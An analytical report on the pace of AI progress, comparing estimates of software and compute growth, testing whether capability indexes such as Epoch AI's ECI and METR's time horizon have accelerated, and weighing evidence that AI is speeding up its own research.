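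Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, and it is almost certainly too large. It divides the growth rate, not the yearly factor, so it would turn 2.7-fold progress a year into 1.12-fold (2.7^(1/9)). The speedrun shows faster progress than that even with the data held fixed.

The main estimates now line up roughly by how much they include:

| Source | What can improve | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
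| Patel and Han | Training recipe, small models | 1.24 |
| Patel and Han | Recipe and public data, small models | 1.57 |
| Gundlach | Methods in the speedrun, fixed data | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Methods, extrapolated to 2023's compute | 2.1 |
| Gundlach | Speedrun methods plus data | 2.2 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | All pretraining software | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All software, including post-training | 10 |

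Ho's estimate of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, is much higher than the others partly because it includes post-training, which they leave out. Early reasoning models alone reduced the compute needed on tests such as GPQA roughly 10-fold. But Ho's estimate is also the least certain in the table, because few developers publish how much compute they use for post-training, and Ho describes the evidence as shoddy.

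### Adding up the three inputs

Training compute grows 5-fold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude. Spending accounts for 0.54 of that and hardware price-performance for 0.15, with the difference due to rounding. The combined growth from hardware, spending and software depends on which rate of software progress we add.

| Software, yearly factor | Software, orders of magnitude | Total, orders of magnitude | Growth in effective compute | Software's share |
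|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 8-fold | 23% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.18 | 15-fold | 41% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 50-fold | 59% |

After three years, effective compute would have grown about 500-fold at the rate in the first row and 125,000-fold at the rate in the last. Any single figure for effective compute therefore depends mostly on which estimate of software progress is used.

On every row, effective compute grows at least 8-fold a year, and hardware contributes the least of the three inputs, at 9% to 17% of the growth. Spending contributes 32% to 60%, so growth would slow considerably if budgets stopped rising. If the other two inputs kept their pace, effective compute would then grow 2.3-fold a year on the first row, 4.3-fold on the second and 14-fold on the third.

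Even those figures may be too high, because the calculation treats software as independent of compute. The usual model is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme alternative, capability = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. With T fixed, improving A eventually stops raising capability, which would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development without more chips. The real world lies somewhere between the two models.

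Mertens and colleagues find an even larger role for compute, attributing 88% of the latest top model's score on MMLU-Pro to scale. But in their data the top model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold in about two years, compared with 25-fold on the usual trend, so the result is weak evidence about a typical year.

For the growth of frontier models, I would use 3-fold a year as a cautious figure for pretraining, and I think 10-fold a year is plausible once post-training is included.

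### Has software progress sped up?

Software progress probably sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but the evidence is indirect. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Training compute didn't start growing faster to match, and many of the best models of that period used little more compute than GPT-4. If the index is a fair scale, better software is the obvious explanation. Ho also thinks a recent speed-up is possible.

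*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in 2025 that the rate of software progress had risen from about 1.68-fold a year in 2020 to perhaps 4-fold. Byrnes suspects that the newer figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. That recovery looks like a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but a normal estimate of the company's training compute already includes it.

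The speedrun record has not fallen at a steady rate. The record time fell 15-fold in the first eight months but then hardly moved until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. It fell by about a fifth over the next three months and by another 39% by March 2026. This later progress was still far slower than at the start, when entrants were catching up with published research.

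Ho's 10-fold estimate includes post-training, while the 2.7-fold estimate, which uses models up to 2023, does not, so the gap between them doesn't show that software progress has more than tripled. A proper test would apply one method to two periods, but too little information about post-training compute is public to do that well for the years since reasoning models appeared.

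## Testing whether capability growth has sped up

It is easier to test capability for acceleration than software progress, because several measures of capability cover the years both before and after reasoning models appeared. A sound test has five steps:

1. Choose the measure and its scale before looking at the trend. For METR's time horizon, the natural choice is a logarithmic scale.
2. Decide which models to include. Epoch AI and METR usually include only those that set a record on release.
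3. List the rival curves, starting with a straight line, which represents a constant rate.
4. Fit each curve to the models released before some date and measure how far it misses the later ones. Then move the date forward and repeat.
5. Leave out a few models at a time and check whether the same curve still predicts best.

Step 4 matters because a line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one. Barring luck, it will predict new data better only if the bend reflects a real change.

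### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI carried out this kind of test in April 2026, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, using four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics results, covering school contests and research-level problems
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code.

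Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are constants chosen to give the best fit.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and others | One jump and one change of rate |
| Line with at most one bend | a + bt, with a possible change of b | At most one change of rate, at any date |
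| Line plus logarithm | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rate rises, but by less each year |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rate rises at a speed set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024. It then added one model at a time, refitted the curves and calculated the root mean square error on later models. This is the square root of the average squared miss, so large misses count heavily. The main comparison used models from the following six months. Epoch AI chose that span beforehand so that it couldn't pick one that favoured a particular curve.

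The choice of models can also create a false acceleration. If developers start releasing the same improvements in small monthly steps instead of one large yearly step, the best public model will be closer on average to the best internal one, and progress will look faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which removed this effect by drawing a line between each record and the next. All four led to the same broad conclusions.

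Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. But several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data available in April couldn't rule out continuing acceleration.

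The two-line curve also had the unfair advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line. The curve describes the past well, but its success doesn't show that anyone could have used it to predict the change. The case against a constant rate is stronger, because some of the curves that did well didn't rely on this hindsight.

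The WeirdML data showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their training on that kind of work. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the speed-up wasn't general.

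### The ECI rose faster, but steadily

In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the two trend lines for the ECI. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the non-reasoning rate.

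Both lines are straight, so they describe a single speed-up, not continuing acceleration.

We can run one round of the test on models from early 2026. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores and two lines fitted to record-setting models released up to December 2025. One line is fitted to every such model since GPT-4, and the other only to reasoning models.

| Model | Release (2026) | Actual score | Predicted by one line for all | Predicted by the reasoning line |
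|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5 | 156.2 | 155.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5 | 158.6 | 156.2 | 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.7 | 157.9 | 159.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 162.5 | 159.5 | 160.7 |

The reasoning line predicts better, with a root mean square error of 1.8 points against 2.7. But three of the four models scored at least a point above it, which could be a sign of further acceleration.

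Most of that sign of a speedup disappeared over the summer. Claude Fable 5 set the record on June 9, and no model had beaten it by September 1, when Epoch AI collected the data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, both about two points below Epoch AI's trend line. The record rose at 15 points a year from December 11 to June 9, but at only 10 points a year if we measure to September 1. The pause doesn't show a slowdown either, because it had lasted only 84 days, and the first three records set by reasoning models were 96 and 104 days apart.

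### Where the autumn's models should fall

Epoch AI's line reaches 168.8 on December 3, 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. If progress had fallen back to 6 points a year in June, the best model in early December would score about 165.1, just below the interval. If the pace had doubled instead, it would score about 175.7, just above the interval. Even a large change of pace therefore takes about half a year to detect with the index.

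Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). They needed only a score above 162.5 to do that, so the ranking doesn't show that they were on or above the line.

The best indication of where the capability indexes stand comes from a METR note of December 5. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on the note, reports that OpenAI's perplexity figures break with their earlier trend but that the ECI does not. Neither does the MCI, an index METR modelled for its November update. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens, which perplexity would miss because it scores each token separately. Judging by the ECI and MCI, progress up to the end of 2026 was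 fast but steady.

Anyone repeating the check should take the model's score and the trend line from the same version of the index, because old scores change each time Epoch AI refits the ECI with new results. In a version from around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September their scores were 153.1 and 153.3, which reversed their order. One point equals nearly four weeks of progress on the current trend, so a shift of that size can move a model from just below the line to just above it.

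### Anthropic's models sped up more than the frontier

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) points to a second, more recent speed-up inside one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress since October 2025 has been roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and included unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the analysis.

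*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) offers an alternative to describing those data with a steeper line alone. It redraws METR's graph, whose trend line rises 29 points a year, with a one-off jump at Claude Mythos, a new and larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This matches the points quite well, and it still means Anthropic sped up, but by less than a factor of two.

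Anthropic also sped up on the public index. The score of its best released model rose by 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and then by 12.5 points in the six and a half months to Claude Fable 5, or 23 points a year. But about 5 of those 12.5 points were catching up, because GPT-5.2 Pro was already 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Since a company can catch up quickly without the frontier moving any faster, the public frontier is the better test of whether AI as a whole has sped up, although unreleased models may be further ahead of it than they used to be.

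### Did the change come before reasoning models?

A breakpoint analysis estimates from the data when the pace changed. Epoch AI did this for models from December 2021 to December 2025, testing 5,000 possible dates and fitting two line segments that met at each one. In the best fit, the segments met on April 8, 2024, and the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. That was five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

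Epoch AI used two standard scores, the AIC and the BIC, to check whether the bend was worth including. Both combine the size of a curve's errors with a penalty for each adjustable number, and a lower score is better. The penalty is 2 points on the AIC and the natural logarithm of the number of observations on the BIC, which is 2.8 for the 17 record-setting models here.

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | AIC | BIC |
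|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

A gap of d points corresponds to odds of about e^(d/2) to 1, which gives 13 to 1 in favour of the bent line on the AIC and 6 to 1 on the BIC. This is moderate evidence, and the odds are probably a little too high, because searching thousands of dates gives the bent line more freedom than the penalty allows for. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 90% of the samples on the AIC and about 80% on the BIC.

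The date of the change is much less certain than the change itself. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before the first reasoning models. But the method requires the two segments to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jump in September, the joined line has to start climbing steeply months earlier to pass near the new points, so an April bend is compatible with a September jump.

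The scores of non-reasoning models are better evidence of an earlier change. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, the best score for a non-reasoning model rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The published rate of 6 points a year is therefore an average of a year with almost no progress and a year at nearly twice that rate.

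Without GPT-4, the non-reasoning line rises 10.8 points a year, and reasoning models have improved only 1.3 times as fast. GPT-4 belongs in the fit because it was the best model of its time, but its score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and the fitted rate depends heavily on it. If its true score were 121, the non-reasoning rate would be 8.7 points a year instead of 6.4.

METR's data also hint that the speed-up started early. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model, had a time horizon of about 30 minutes in METR's original measurements. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, had one of 22 minutes. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, but the data show no sign that the reasoning model was ahead.

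Most likely, progress stalled after GPT-4, picked up in early 2024, and then jumped and sped up somewhat more because of reasoning models. Reasoning models probably don't explain the whole increase from 6 to 14 points a year.

### METR's time horizon

METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every 7 months for models from 2019 to early 2025. In the paper that introduced the measure, METR compared an exponential curve with a straight line and a hyperbola, and reported that the exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth showed no sign of levelling off. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small errors in that part can produce very different predictions of where the curve will level off.

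Later data give shorter doubling times. METR published these estimates in January 2026, when it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Part of the decrease down each column, which looks like continuing acceleration, comes from the trends' starting dates. On the new tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and its November version had 3.6. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out this stall.

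Comparing individual models avoids some of that problem. From GPT-4's November 2023 version to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the time horizon grew from 3.6 minutes to 60, doubling every 117 days. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it grew to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days. By this comparison, the pace rose once, around the beginning of 2024, and then stayed at one doubling about every four months.

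Changes in the tasks also made the trend steeper, because the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take them eight hours or more.

In 2026 even the larger set of tasks became too easy to measure the best models. On November 20, METR released a further update by Kinniment and colleagues with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

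We can compare that with what each earlier rate predicted for a year after Claude Opus 4.5:

- Doubling every 196 days: 19 hours
- Doubling every 131 days: 37 hours
- Doubling every 89 days: 92 hours

A working week is about 40 hours, so the middle rate was almost exactly right. The comparison is rough, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and "about a week" is imprecise. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within METR's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for its 131-day estimate. The November result therefore supports the faster pace but doesn't show a further increase. It is also below the more than 100 hours by the end of the year that Cotra forecast in March, after being surprised by Claude Opus 4.6.

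METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, and a four-month rate came from later data. News reports can make the change look smaller than it was by attributing the four-month rate to the original chart, as Faisal and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) both do. A reader who compares four months with 3.6 will conclude that little has changed since the chart first appeared.

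### Can errors in the time horizon create a false speed-up?

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculation, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the horizons equally doesn't change the trend.

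ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the times for easier ones, and the measured growth is slower than the real growth.

The acceleration doesn't seem to be just an artefact of the scale's uneven difficulty. Fithian found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Frontier models passed through this range between 2023 and late 2024, so some of the rapid growth in 2024 may be an artefact. But the time horizon kept doubling about every four months in 2025, when the frontier was above 30 minutes and each doubling was harder to achieve. If anything, correcting for difficulty would make growth look faster in 2025 than in 2024.

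Another check is to compare growth at different success rates. In METR's model, as METR (2026) sets it out, the time horizon at success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β). With β at 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β fell to 0.6 in newer models, it would be only a tenth, and growth in the 50% horizon would exaggerate growth in the work a model can do reliably. METR finds that the two trends are very similar, which suggests that this hasn't been a large problem. METR also corrected a mistake in how its program fitted these curves on March 3, 2026, so estimates from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable.

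The time horizon may also become a less reliable measure of capability once it grows beyond a week. A team can usefully divide a project that would take one person a month, unlike a one-hour debugging job. Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the time a large team needs may therefore be a better measure of difficulty than the time one person needs. Long projects might then be little harder for AI than their parts, and the time horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in capability. A sudden acceleration from now on would be weaker evidence of faster capability growth than the one in 2024.

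### What caused the faster pace?

The use of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better-targeted data increased at about the same time, so trends alone aren't enough to separate their effects. Comparing pairs of related models helps more.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, less than a month later. It made R1 by training V3's pretrained network further, mainly with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's estimates imply that this took about 18% as much compute as training V3. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, up from V3's 133.1, which is about a year's gain on the fitted trend for non-reasoning models. Such a large gain from so little extra compute is strong evidence that reinforcement learning was one of the causes.

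Some of that gain doesn't seem to require long reasoning at the time of answering. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. The new version scored 137.1, which is 60% of the way from the original V3's score to R1's. The improvement presumably came from better training after pretraining, including better data, though we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

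Using more computing on each answer accounts for a modest part of the recent trend. Five of the 13 reasoning models that set ECI records are "pro" versions, which use this extra computing. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points more than GPT-5.5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the score rose at 12 points a year, slightly less than the 14 points a year for the whole frontier.

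Targeted training would also explain why progress on WeirdML was steady while progress in mathematics, which suits reinforcement learning well, sped up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) likewise attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier, rather than to companies putting more effort into research.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the most likely cause of the jump in late 2024. It explains less well why non-reasoning models were already improving quickly that spring, unless developers were using it on coding before they released anything called a reasoning model. Better data is at least as plausible a cause of that earlier improvement.

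### How general is the acceleration?

Epoch AI points out that all three measures on which progress sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming. Progress on work that is harder to check may have accelerated less, or not at all.

METR's November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is weak at such tasks now, but not how quickly it is improving, because METR has no comparable series from 2023.

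*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but they suggest that the benchmark trend doesn't fully carry over to everyday research.

The three measures also aren't independent, because the same few companies' models set the records on all three, and developers train for the same kinds of test.

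The number of observations is also small. Epoch AI's two ECI lines use 13 reasoning models and 10 others, and METR's January trend used 11 record-setting models. Epoch AI began its forecasts with as few as four or five points per curve. With so little data, researchers can detect a clear change from one rate to another but not its exact date or shape.

These objections narrow the claim but don't refute it. AI's progress on checkable technical work sped up in 2024, probably by a factor of 1.3 to 3 on the ECI. It is still unclear whether its other abilities sped up too.

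### Is the faster rate temporary?

At the beginning of 2026 there was a good argument that progress would soon slow. Developers couldn't keep multiplying the computing power used for reinforcement learning tenfold every few months once it made up a large share of their budgets. On this view, progress would return to the old seven-month doubling in 2026 or 2027.

Doubling every 3.5 months for two years multiplies the time horizon by about 116, compared with about 11 at the seven-month rate. Even if the burst then ended and growth returned to its old pace, models would remain roughly two years ahead of the old trend.

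Forecasts based on reinforcement learning had already failed in the opposite direction. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours, and there were no very large jumps in progress that year.

The slowdown hadn't arrived by late 2026. The ECI rose slightly faster than its earlier trend in the first half of the year and paused over the summer, but METR said in December that it hadn't broken trend. The time horizon was still doubling about every four months in November. If the doubling time had returned to seven months, the time horizon would have been about 19 hours, half of what METR reported.

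That doesn't refute the argument, which allowed for a slowdown in 2027. The argument may also have been right about reinforcement learning but wrong about overall progress, because gains from pretraining seem to have picked up just as the easy ones from reinforcement learning were running out. The recent break in OpenAI's perplexity trend fits that explanation. If it is correct, the faster pace now depends more on developers continuing to pay for much larger training runs.

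## Checking whether AI is speeding up its own development

The speed-up of 2024 could turn into continuing acceleration if AI takes over enough of the work of improving AI. Better models would do more research, which would lead to the next improvements sooner. Whether growth then keeps speeding up depends on how much AI adds to research and how much that extra research improves AI.

### The feedback loop in symbols

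Let A be the efficiency of software and E the total research effort so far, both set to 1 at the start. The simplest model links them with one constant, r, the returns to research:

A = E^r

Each doubling of research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each month is proportional to A. Each doubling of E takes twice as much work as the one before, but 2^r times as many AI researchers share it. Each doubling of E therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last.

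The table works through r = 2 and r = 0.5, assuming that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Research effort so far (E) | Software (A), r = 2 | Months passed, r = 2 | Software (A), r = 0.5 | Months passed, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 29 |
| 8 | 64 | 21 | 2.8 | 53 |
| 16 | 256 | 22.5 | 4 | 87 |

When r is 2, each doubling of effort takes half as long as the last, which is the pattern of an intelligence explosion. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and software keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate. At the threshold of r = 1, software grows at a constant percentage rate.

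Researchers can estimate r from history. Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, explains the usual reasoning in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). If software has improved faster than research inputs have grown, r is above 1. For steady growth, r is the logarithm of the yearly software factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly effort factor. If research effort has grown 3-fold a year, software progress of 1.6-fold a year gives an r of 0.4, 3-fold gives 1, and 10-fold gives 2.1. The published estimates of software progress cover that whole range, so we can't tell from them whether the loop would take off.

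AI can also speed up research without starting the loop. Suppose r is 1, people's research effort grows 3-fold a year, and AI suddenly makes them ten times as productive but never improves after that. Software would improve 21-fold in the first year, 3.9-fold in the second and 3.2-fold in the third, then settle back to 3-fold a year. Progress keeps accelerating only if the uplift from AI keeps rising, so one measurement of uplift, however large, isn't enough to show continuing acceleration.

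### Asking the staff

The easiest way to measure AI uplift is to ask people how much more they get done with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by November, staff were informally giving a figure of about 12 times.

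People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and the framing may have influenced the answers.

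"Four times" could mean that a researcher finishes the same task in a quarter of the time, or produces four times as much work that is worth less on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends asking employees who understand these distinctions well, even if they aren't a representative sample, and correcting for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy. Cotra uses a strict definition, in which a 10-fold uplift means that a researcher does everything, including thinking, reading and typing, ten times faster. That is worth much more than a team of ten, because ten people have to coordinate.

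### Counting code

Code records can show changes in output without relying on anyone's memory. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged.

Anthropic says the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. AI may write more lines of code to do the same job, and people use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but nobody would have spent that long on them, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

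Epoch AI tried to measure the amount of work in the code rather than its length. It studied OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent whose code is public, and 41 of the project's core contributors. Three AI models read each merged change and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write it without AI. Epoch AI divided the median estimate among the days the contributor had worked on the change, then added up each contributor's daily total.

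| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours' work or more | 24 hours' work or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column shows the share of days when one person merged more code than a skilled engineer could have written unaided in 24 hours of nonstop work. It rose from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% is only two days out of 101. The increase is clearer when measured from the third quarter of 2025, when the share was 0.7%, and nearly all of it came in 2026.

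The 24-hour line is uncertain, because for a typical change the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the models overestimated every change by the same factor, the levels would be too high but the rise would still be real. An error that grew over time would be a more serious problem, because the rise itself could be exaggerated. This could happen if agents write more elaborate code than people do for the same purpose, since the estimates would have become more inflated as agents wrote more of the code. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

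### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

Besides coding, researchers have to choose experiments, wait for them to finish and interpret the results. If coding takes half their working week and AI makes it instantaneous, they can finish at most twice as many projects unless the other work also gets faster.

Researchers can do better than that if extra code can partly replace other work, for instance by automating the analysis of results. The Cobb-Douglas model, which is common in economics, allows for this by multiplying the inputs, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If code and everything else matter equally, each gets a power of one-half, and 8 times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

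Kwa (2026) tried several models of this kind and concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, assuming a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. This is Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half of what remains has little value, the 8-fold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the productivity uplift to 1.6-fold.

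When researchers become more productive by some factor, software progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so if the computing stays fixed, software progress speeds up by only the square root of the productivity factor. Software is also only one part of AI progress. If it provides half the growth in effective compute and training compute provides the other half, doubling the speed of software progress makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

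| Evidence | Labour uplift | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code, all equally useful | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Informal staff reports, November 2026 | 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

On these assumptions, an 8-fold rise in code speeds up AI progress by about a third.

Cotra works backwards from the overall speed-up to the labour uplift needed to produce it. If AI has doubled the speed of overall progress, software must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which would require a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift needed today may be about 10. That is close to the 12 that staff report, but the match is weak evidence because the reports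 are informal and the exponents in the model are guesses.

### What happened when METR ran a trial

A controlled trial randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI and compares the results. In METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source programmers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

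That result is out of date. The tools in that trial were much older than the agents behind the Anthropic and Codex figures, and METR's later data suggest a speedup instead. A second trial began in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the original group 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and the new group 4% less (15% less to 9% more). An 18% time saving means working about 1.2 times as fast.

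METR (2026) announced in February that these results were unreliable, mainly because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One programmer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

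For example, suppose a programmer has two tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, one takes 9 hours and the other takes 1, so AI cuts the total by half, from 20 hours to 10. If the programmer keeps the second task out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%.

The first trial had some of this bias too. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define. The trial therefore measured a slowdown only on the tasks people submitted, and AI may have helped more with the rest.

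In the second trial, programmers often worked on something else while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

METR is considering changes to the design. Assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would stop participants from holding back particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would also help, but participants would no longer choose their own work. Neither trial studied researchers at an AI company, where it would presumably be even harder to find volunteers to work without AI.

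### When AI runs the experiments

Researchers can also test agents on research directly. The results are very good when a program can score the answer.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

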